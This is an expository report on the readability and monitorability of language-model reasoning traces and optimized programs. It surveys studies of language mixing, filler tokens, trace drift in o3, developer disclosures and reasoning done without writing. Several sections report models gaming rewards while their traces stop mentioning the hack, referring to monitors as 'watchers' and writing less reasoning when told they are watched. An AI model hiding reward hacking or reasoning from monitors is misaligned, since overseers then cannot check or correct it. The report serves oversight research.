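Researchers have tested language mixing more directly than any other kind of strange text. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin et al., 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons in both English and Chinese. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers when the problems were in Chinese and 0.6% when they were in English.

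Some language switches look like shorthand. In the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model writes the English word "undefined", which takes one token. The two usual Chinese expressions take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.

Li and colleagues then blocked English words, but not formulas, while the model worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, blocking English raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model had seen such questions mostly in Chinese, so switching to English made it less accurate on them.

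They also compared solutions with and without a single switch, including some switches they forced. In 76% of the 2,670 cases from the Gaokao questions, the switch made no difference to whether the answer was right. In 14% it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in 10% it did the reverse. Changing one word can change the rest of a solution, so some of these gains and losses may be due to chance. A small classifier that predicted which switches would help raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, though the gains varied a lot between test splits.

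Li and colleagues concede that the block itself may have lowered accuracy by forbidding words the model was about to use. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) suggests that blocking need not be harmful. The study restricted the script in which three models could reason but left the final answer unrestricted. The models had 14 to 70 billion parameters and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The task was a logic puzzle in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth.

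On puzzles in English, French or Chinese, models were about as accurate when restricted to the language's own script as when they reasoned freely. On puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, they did worst in the native script, and restricting them to Latin or Chinese characters made them more accurate than letting them reason freely. For Hindi, switching to the Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, so the benefit in these puzzles came from using a language the model handles well rather than from mixing two such languages.

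The models' internal activity fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of the largest model as it worked on Hindi puzzles. The most likely words were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers.

Reward can make language mixing more common, but perhaps not only because mixing helps. Li and colleagues examined saved versions of a small model during reinforcement learning and found that the share of mixed-language answers rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. Up to step 800, mixed answers scored higher on average than single-language ones, so training would have favoured them. At step 1,200 single-language answers scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56, yet they had disappeared by step 1,800. The percentages are consistent with as few as 64 answers per version, so the reversal could be noise. If it is real, mixing kept spreading after mixed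 answers had stopped scoring higher.

Li and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-R1. One would expect the opposite from DeepSeek-AI's account of the two models. The researchers think this may be because they always took the most likely token, which can hide language switches that random sampling would produce.

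### Dots in place of words

A trace can help even if it contains no information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of digit strings, the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both positions (7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3).

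On longer lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately, even with five times as much training. When it could write a row of dots first, it reached 100% accuracy. Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, though the calculation doesn't appear in the text. At one dot, the network can add a pair of strings, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes the sum.

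The trick was hard to learn, however. The training data had to include written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums, mixed with examples in which dots replaced those sums. Written solutions in which each step depended on the one before, as in ordinary reasoning, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues did not test whether a model would learn the trick through reinforcement learning. In earlier tests, two commercial models from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

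Dots also can't replace every kind of reasoning. They let a model do more calculations in parallel, but a result moves up a layer each time it passes from one dot to another, and the number of layers is fixed. A written result is fed back in at the first layer, so the chain can continue as long as the text does. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a version of this for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A written trace needs a number of tokens roughly proportional to the length of the string. Using only dots, an idealised transformer would need a number of them that grows faster than any power of the length.

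This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the written tokens. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that people should treat reasoning tokens as stored intermediate results of a computation, regardless of what the words would mean to an English reader.

### Traces that belong to another problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models on reasoning that was wrong for the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next. A line such as `create 5 7 c3 c9` means that the algorithm has added the cell at column 5, row 7 to its list of cells to explore, and that the cell is three steps from the start and an estimated nine from the goal. Because the format is exact, a program can check every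 step.

The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces shuffled so that each described a different maze. A third model saw only the solutions. All three started from random weights.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
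| Long corridors, few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, but it found paths about as often as the model trained on correct ones. A second pair of models was trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on shuffled traces found paths 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

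Shuffling some of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. The extra positions may also have given the network room to calculate, as the dots did in 3SUM, but the experiment doesn't test this.

After further training with an outcome reward, the model trained on correct traces for the randomly walled mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is a clear example of traces losing their original meaning while answers improve. The first model trained on correct traces did not show this effect, and its traces stayed about 98% valid on the kind of maze it was trained on. The validity test is also strict, since one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid.

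The results show that a trace can improve accuracy without describing the solution. This may not be true of mathematical arguments written in words, because mazes are very different from the problems people give language models, and these models were not trained on human text.

### Useful for training, tiring to read

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares how useful reasoning traces are for training models with how people rate them. The researchers trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a short passage overlapped in time. They trained them on traces from DeepSeek-R1, on summaries or explanations of those traces written by another model, or on short correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

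DeepSeek-R1's own traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's correct traces were among the worst. But people found the program's traces easier to follow. They rated them 4.84 out of 5 on whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 3.46 for the R1 traces. They rated the mental effort at 2.31 for the program's traces and 4.65 for R1's. Each kind of trace had 25 raters, who read five examples.

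*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion study with the same kinds of traces, calls correctness and interpretability a possible "albatross" for accuracy, which is a stronger claim than its comparison supports. The readable versions were also much shorter (the summaries were limited to 100 words), so the models may have learned less from them because they contained less. Nobody tested clearly written traces that were as long and detailed as R1's.

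### Answers that come before the reasoning

Researchers can also ask when a model settles on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the trace is

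$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k \,\|\, p_T),$$

where $JS$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 0.9. With natural logarithms, each early token contributes 0.37 and the score is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the score is zero.

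Their second measure is sufficiency. Another model receives the trace, with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a trace that merely repeats the question can pass.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzles, rewarding only the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Traces that scored well on either measure before training tended to score well afterwards, which supports the prediction that a good starting point persists. In one task, which requires a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. That plan is easy to read but doesn't help anyone check the answer.

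A low score could still be misleading, since a trace that stops halfway is also unfamiliar text. So the team trained new models to answer the same puzzles directly. These models scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that reasoned where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points lower where either measure was high. Because this comparison uses no edited text, it is the best evidence so far that some traces don't help the model reach its answer. The tasks where both measures were low were ones the model could learn to solve without writing anything down, like the loan decisions in the vestigial reasoning experiments.

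On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on up to 512 reasoning traces from a stronger model, without the answers, and then applied the outcome reward. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at up to 0.75 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy reached 50 to 63% with the larger sets of traces, compared with about 30% without any. The traces also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to clearer writing alone. Adding either measure to the reward also made traces more useful, with about the same accuracy as the outcome reward alone.

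### Handing the trace to a weaker model

A trace that helps the model that wrote it may not help other readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes an experiment in which two small models continued traces from 12 open reasoning models, starting from longer and longer portions. The score is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank by help to weaker models |
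|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th of 12 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |

Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to write less helpful traces (a correlation of -0.39). Longer traces helped more, but the ranking stayed similar after a correction for length. The models differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy made the traces less helpful.

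Testing traces on small models can't replace testing them on human readers. DeepSeek-R1's traces were among the most useful to small models, but participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found them more tiring than any of the alternatives. People get bored by repetition and would rather skip some steps that a small model may need.

More helpful traces were also easier for small models to check, at least in mathematics. The researchers had a small model look for wrong solutions and scored it from 0 to 1 on how many it caught and how rarely it raised a false alarm. When a larger model had planted the errors, the small model scored 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. When those two models had made the errors themselves, the scores were 0.80 and 0.47. On graduate-level science questions, more helpful traces were no easier to check once the researchers accounted for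 length, probably because a small model can't check a fact it doesn't know, however clearly the trace states it.

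## The written reasoning of deployed models

Most training experiments described so far used small or open models. The companies that sell the largest models usually keep raw reasoning traces private and show users a summary. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept two reasons for this as legitimate. A competitor could train a model on the traces, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Outsiders therefore depend on the excerpts and statistics that developers publish, and on a few evaluators with special access.

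### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

The reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Bronson Schoen and colleagues counted the odd words and found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 worked on graduate-level science questions than in tests of scheming, so unusual test scenarios don't explain them.

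Some changes in vocabulary are harder to notice. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined saved versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as a monitor or a grading program. If the scenario is about an employee who keeps a log, a reader may think "scoreboard" means something in the employee's office, when it refers to whatever might be scoring the model.

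"Overshadow" is easy to notice in the middle of a chemistry problem, but "watchers" is a normal word in a plausible place, and the researchers had to read many traces by hand before they spotted its new meaning. The same kind of drift occurs in Sullivan and Koller's dog-grooming problem.

The word "Redwood" has already confused expert readers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it noted that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the models they studied seem to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five test scenarios, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". A reader who takes "Redwood" to mean only the organisation would conclude that the model is confused about who is testing it.

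The grammar of these traces is also loose. While considering whether anyone would notice it using a forbidden tool, the model writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can only guess that "vantage" means something like a view or a record.

In an online discussion in 2026, Schoen added that the repeated nonsense words seem to come almost entirely from o3's later safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on the text of traces. Versions from before that step have the shifted meanings without the extreme repetition, so an outcome reward probably didn't cause the strangest passages. The shifts in meaning did develop during reinforcement learning, which fits the prediction about unanchored wording. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report no comparison run with a penalty to keep the wording from drifting, so we can't tell how much such a penalty would have helped.

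### OpenAI's later models, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The excerpts METR published from both models' reasoning traces resemble o3's, including in their use of words such as "marinade" and "illusions".

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. According to its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, and they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Counting scripts can't detect English words used with new meanings, so this measurement doesn't show whether the unusual uses of "watchers" and related words persisted.

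Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's traces became more readable. Two GPT-5.2 traces that OpenAI published contain none of o3's odd words, and Schoen describes the writing in some newer models as much more polished. In March 2026, OpenAI called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But Davies and Bearman point to a later OpenAI report about an incident in which AI agents misbehaved. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' own reasoning, presumably because it expected readers to struggle with the original.

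Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In the passages Davies and Bearman quote, the company describes the model's traces as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but calls monitoring them "more challenging compared to past models".

Anthropic's Claude models are known for reasoning traces in clear English, but the company used to train those traces directly. According to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, Anthropic has said that it stopped doing so with Claude 4.5. Models since then still began by imitating traces from earlier models, and in some training episodes the grading software received the traces by accident. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suspects that the style Claude is trained to use in its answers also carries over into its reasoning. If so, no Claude model so far shows what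 outcome reward alone does to a trace.

OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake, accidentally grading some models' traces during training. It concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

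### What the developers report

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information, including "naturalness", which is close to readability. They rated all three companies "partial" on naturalness. The only item that all three disclosed in full was how much reading the trace helps a monitor that also sees the model's actions.

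Davies and Bearman recommend measuring naturalness as an average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model, calibrated against human ratings, would score how well a person who knows the user's language can follow the reasoning without outside help. An earlier version of the audit, from July, proposed a simpler measure, the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language, which would give full marks to "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions."

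Google DeepMind already reports readability roughly in the recommended form. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence, but the three companies define readability differently, so readers can't use their figures to rank the models.

The five items don't include how much training pressure a company put on the traces. Davies and Bearman explain that outsiders often couldn't verify such a figure, and that companies treat their training methods as commercial secrets. Even if a company disclosed all five items, readers therefore couldn't tell from them why its model's traces are readable.

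### The dispute over drift

That question was central to an online argument in 2026. Schoen holds that outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words unless the developer does something to prevent it. On this view, a company whose traces suddenly become polished English has probably trained on the text of the traces, whether or not it says so. Schoen compares the altered language to hasty personal notes, which may be useless to anyone but their writer, and doesn't expect models to invent a new language.

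Besides o3, Schoen cites the hard-to-read traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Schoen doesn't count Gemini or xAI's Grok as evidence either way, because nobody outside the companies knows what optimization pressure was applied to their traces.

The pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and 1a3orn instead regard o3 as an outlier. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and other families, and found none remotely as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning, so neither factor seems to explain o3's language. nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning that starts out readable will stay readable through later training, and offers the Claude models since 4.5 as a possible example.

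1a3orn adds that odd text is inefficient, so better training should remove it. To see whether models develop an efficient private shorthand, 1a3orn studied DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces became terser as they went on, dropping verbs and the spaces after commas, which looks like compression because the developers had penalized length. But the model also shortened the animals' names, which used more tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the shortened forms "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

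1a3orn found another clue in a spelling mistake. The model sometimes slipped into Chinese, and once wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*, and people confuse them when they type Chinese by sound and pick the wrong character from the list. A language model doesn't type by sound, so it most likely picked up the error from human writing. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write when they are working fast.

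The token counts are good evidence against an optimized code, at least in that passage. They are weaker evidence against Schoen's view, because Schoen never predicted such a code. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also a poor test of what happens without countermeasures, because its developers rewarded it for staying in one language. Shorthand that comes from human notes can still be hard for other people to follow.

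1a3orn at first suspected that researchers had picked the strangest one in a thousand excerpts from OpenAI's models, but withdrew this after seeing how often the odd words occurred. The discovery about o3's safety training surprised both sides. It weakens the evidence linking outcome reward to o3's most bizarre text. It also makes it harder to assume that other companies' traces are readable because of direct training, since direct training apparently made o3's traces less readable.

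The number of independent cases of severe drift is also unclear. 1a3orn thinks OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, in which case they inherited their odd words from o3 and shouldn't be counted as a separate case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a separate case, but the evidence about it is mixed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gives it an illegibility score of 4.59, compared with 4.30 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Going by these figures, the readable examples that DeepSeek-AI added for R1 made little difference. But nostalgebraist finds R1's traces perfectly readable in practice and doubts its score.

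Each side also accuses the other of holding a view that no evidence could change. nostalgebraist objects that if secret training can explain any readable trace, reading more traces is pointless. Schoen complains that the other two blame poor training for every unreadable trace, and asks what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

### Observations that would decide it

Some observations would come out differently under the two views:

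| Observation | If drift is the default | If a readable start is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A long run on outcome reward from a readable start, with no training on the traces | New meanings accumulate | The wording stays close to the start |
| Saved versions of several companies' models from before safety training | Most show shifts like o3's | Few apart from OpenAI's do |
| A new model that starts from o3-like traces with the odd passages filtered out | The oddities return during training | They don't return |
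| Full disclosure of what training touched the traces | The readable models all had direct training | Some had none |

The first would be the cleanest test, but it would need a long run. It would also need human readers who know the words' ordinary meanings, because automatic counts would probably miss a case like "watchers".

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report about a small training run that put direct pressure on the traces. The researchers looked at reward hacking, which means getting the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the traces were hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly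 constant.

The second run weakly supports the view that wording persists under outcome reward. The run was small, and a steady count of certain words doesn't show that they kept their meanings. The first run supports Schoen's advice to ask how a readable trace came about, because direct pressure changed the vocabulary considerably, and a trace that no longer mentions the hack may read as smoothly as before.

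### Reasoning that is never written down

A model can also do part of its reasoning without writing anything, in which case even a readable trace is incomplete. This became a practical concern with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, six months after calling its models easy to monitor. The model's system card, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than those models did and that this was not intentional.

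The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. AISI rated each problem by its estimate of how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, though the model itself answers much faster. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes of student time.

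A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), finds a similar range using a different method. It uses 37 sets of tasks, including puzzles, science questions and programming. For the main estimate, the researchers took the 31 sets with short answers, fitted a curve of success rate against the time people need to do the tasks, and found where it falls to 50%. For GPT-5.5, this was 3 minutes.

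The method barely worked for Astra, because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The raw curve gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary task sets, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. When a reader questioned the imaginary tasks, the researchers conceded that their method was not very principled.

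The scores on individual tasks don't depend on that assumption:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The researchers gave Astra a different prompt that helped it answer immediately, which may explain some of the gain. But the improvement on chains of look-ups is notable because a model has to finish each step before it can start the next, and Astra completed ten steps in a row without an error. Korbak and colleagues may still be right that long enough chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text, but Astra can evidently complete longer chains without writing them out than GPT-5.5 could.

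Unlike Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, Astra can also use meaningless filler. When the researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of each question, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points.

Outcome reward is probably not the main cause of this change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), found that models are better at reasoning without writing it down when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. The study found a different effect from reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, which could make a model better at controlling what it writes in its trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation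 between base-model perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

Astra's architecture is in dispute. Press reports said it is a "looped transformer", a network that repeats its calculations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This would allow more reasoning steps per written word. OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent, and Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the looped design.

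If text prediction is the main driver, the protections discussed earlier won't help much. A KL penalty or a readable starting model can preserve the wording of a trace, but neither makes a model write down a step it can do without writing. Developers also have a strong reason to keep lowering perplexity, because lower perplexity generally makes models more capable. Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

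They also call their measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it is free to. According to ifeng, AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but still struggle to keep it out when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

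## Ways of keeping programs and proofs readable

A search or training process that returns an unreadable program could often have returned a readable one that does the same job. Developers can steer it toward readable results by changing the score, the task or the building blocks. They can also keep a readable version next to the optimized one, or rewrite the result afterwards. Most tests of these methods measured a proxy for readability, such as length, and few involved people reading the results.

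### Charging for size

Genetic programming needed a remedy for useless code early on, because its programs fill up with it when length isn't penalized. The usual remedy, parsimony pressure, lowers a program's score as its size grows. Suppose each passed test adds 1 point and each instruction subtracts 0.01. A program can then use up to 100 extra instructions to pass one more test without lowering its score. If each instruction subtracts 0.5, it can use only two, and the search may favour shorter programs that pass fewer tests.

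According to *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (2020), it is difficult to choose how much weight to give program size, and researchers generally have to experiment. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes two methods that need no weight. One uses size only to break ties between programs that score the same. The other treats performance and size as separate goals and keeps the programs that no other program beats on both, so a person can choose among versions of different sizes.

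Choosing the shorter of two equally correct programs would remove the duplicate "move X,Y" in Massalin's example without losing any correct answers. But it would also favor the three-instruction sign function over a longer version that spells out the three cases, because both are always correct.

Size penalties also have a justification unrelated to readability. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) explains them as a limit on how many program structures the search can choose from. With fewer structures available, the search is less likely to pick one that fits the test data only by chance.

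### Scoring readability itself

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, had 120 people rate the readability of short pieces of code and built a measure that predicts such ratings from simple features of the text. The measure was about 80% effective, better than a human rater on average. In their data, blank lines mattered more to the ratings than comments did.

Such a score works for comparing code that people wrote in good faith, but an optimizer could raise it by adding blank lines without making the code any less confusing. Static checkers, which inspect code without running it, have a similar weakness. According to *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), they measure the proportion of comments but not whether the comments help anyone.

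The measures can also miss real improvements. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which neither Buse and Weimer's measure nor a later one adequately detected improvements to source code. In another study, scores sometimes fell after programmers edited code to make it more readable. In a third, none of the 121 measures tested tracked how well people understood code. Part of the difficulty may be that readers care about things that are hard to count. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), developers' readability ratings correlated most strongly with naming, length, how easy the code's goal was to understand and how well the code read from top to bottom.

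Some researchers have used quality scores as training rewards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such work, describes REAL, a system that rewards both working code and good scores from program-analysis tools. When its developers rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects for the tools to find. Adding tests to the reward rules out empty programs, but a model can still score well on the tools without writing code that is easier to read. The review found no well-documented study that trained a model with a learned readability reward and then checked the result with an independent measure. In one project it covers, the AI judge that scored the results had also labelled the training data, and the gains looked smaller when a different judge scored them.

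### Using a reviewer's judgement

Merge-based benchmarks such as FrontierCode already score code by maintainers' criteria. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether AI models can stand in for the reviewers of Lean's library Mathlib. It used 218 pairs of proofs, each pairing a contributor's first version, which reviewers had sent back, with the version they finally accepted. A judge model scored each proof separately, from 1 to 10, on five qualities, including structural clarity and how well the proof used the existing library.

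The best judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of pairs, and the weakest of the six did so in 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%. In one pair, the first version proved a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced that proof with a single line. The judge searched the library, found the existing result and marked the first version down, which a formula based on line length or comments could not have done.

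The judges were inconsistent, though. Rerunning a judge on the same proofs changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Caldwell suggests using the scores as a training reward but has not tried it. The best judge cost $1.39 per pair, or about $0.70 per proof. At that price, scoring as many outputs as DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced in training (5.3 million) would cost about $3.7 million.

### Changing goals and costly connections

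Another approach makes a clear structure useful to the search itself. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits made of simple logic gates and switched the goal every 20 generations between

- (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
- (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The goals differ only in how they combine the two XORs. A circuit that computes each XOR in a separate part needs only a small change when the goal switches, while a tangled circuit may need rebuilding. The changing goals produced circuits with separate parts, and a fixed goal generally did not.

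Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got a similar result without changing the goal. They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to output whether there was an object on each side. One group of 50 runs selected networks only for correct answers. The other also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion affected selection only a quarter of the time.

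They measured modularity with a score called $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside a network's clusters with the number expected in a random network. After 25,000 generations, the two groups differed clearly. The last two rows come from further runs, in which they took perfect networks and changed the goal:

| | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
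| Networks that kept left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers, median network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks with perfect scores existed at many levels of modularity, so selecting only for correct answers did not favor the modular ones. The connection cost pushed the search toward networks with low connection costs, which were usually modular. These networks also performed better. Clune and colleagues suggest this was because the networks had fewer connections to adjust, and because a mutation in the part that handled the left side was less likely to disturb the part that handled the right.

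A cost on connections separates the parts, while a cost on instructions can produce something like the carry-flag trick. A likely reason for the difference is that connections are interactions between parts, which a reader also has to keep track of. Thompson's circuit was hard to understand largely because so many of its parts affected one another. But Clune and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain the evolved networks. The networks' modules have no names, and the connection cost raised modularity even on a task that doesn't divide into parts, where the modules may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise.

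### Limiting the building blocks

A search can only use the operations its designers allow. If Massalin's tool had been restricted to comparisons and jumps, it could not have found the carry-flag trick, but the savings would have been lost too. AlphaEvolve uses a looser restriction, having a language model edit ordinary source code, which still allows readable results.

Designers can also let the system build its own vocabulary. DreamCoder, developed by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, alternates between solving small programming tasks and adding recurring pieces of its solutions to a library. On list-processing tasks, it used simpler functions it had already learned to build one that finds the n-th largest number in a list. It could then sort a list by using that function to pick out the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program written in the original operations would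 be far longer and practically impossible to find by blind search. Each library function replaces several of the original operations, which makes programs easier to find and can make them easier to read.

DreamCoder numbers its functions instead of naming them, so readers would need labels like those LILO added. A library also helps readers only if its parts are reused. *Lean Census* (2026) compared AI-written Lean libraries with human-written ones and found that definitions and theorems used only once make up more of the text in the AI-written libraries.

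### Keeping a readable version alongside

The source code of a compiled program is a readable version of this kind, and debug information links it to the machine code. A compiler can make those links more reliable by optimizing less, but the program then runs more slowly. GCC's `-Og` setting leaves out optimizations that interfere with debugging. Skipping even a single pass can help noticeably, as the tests of inlining in clang showed.

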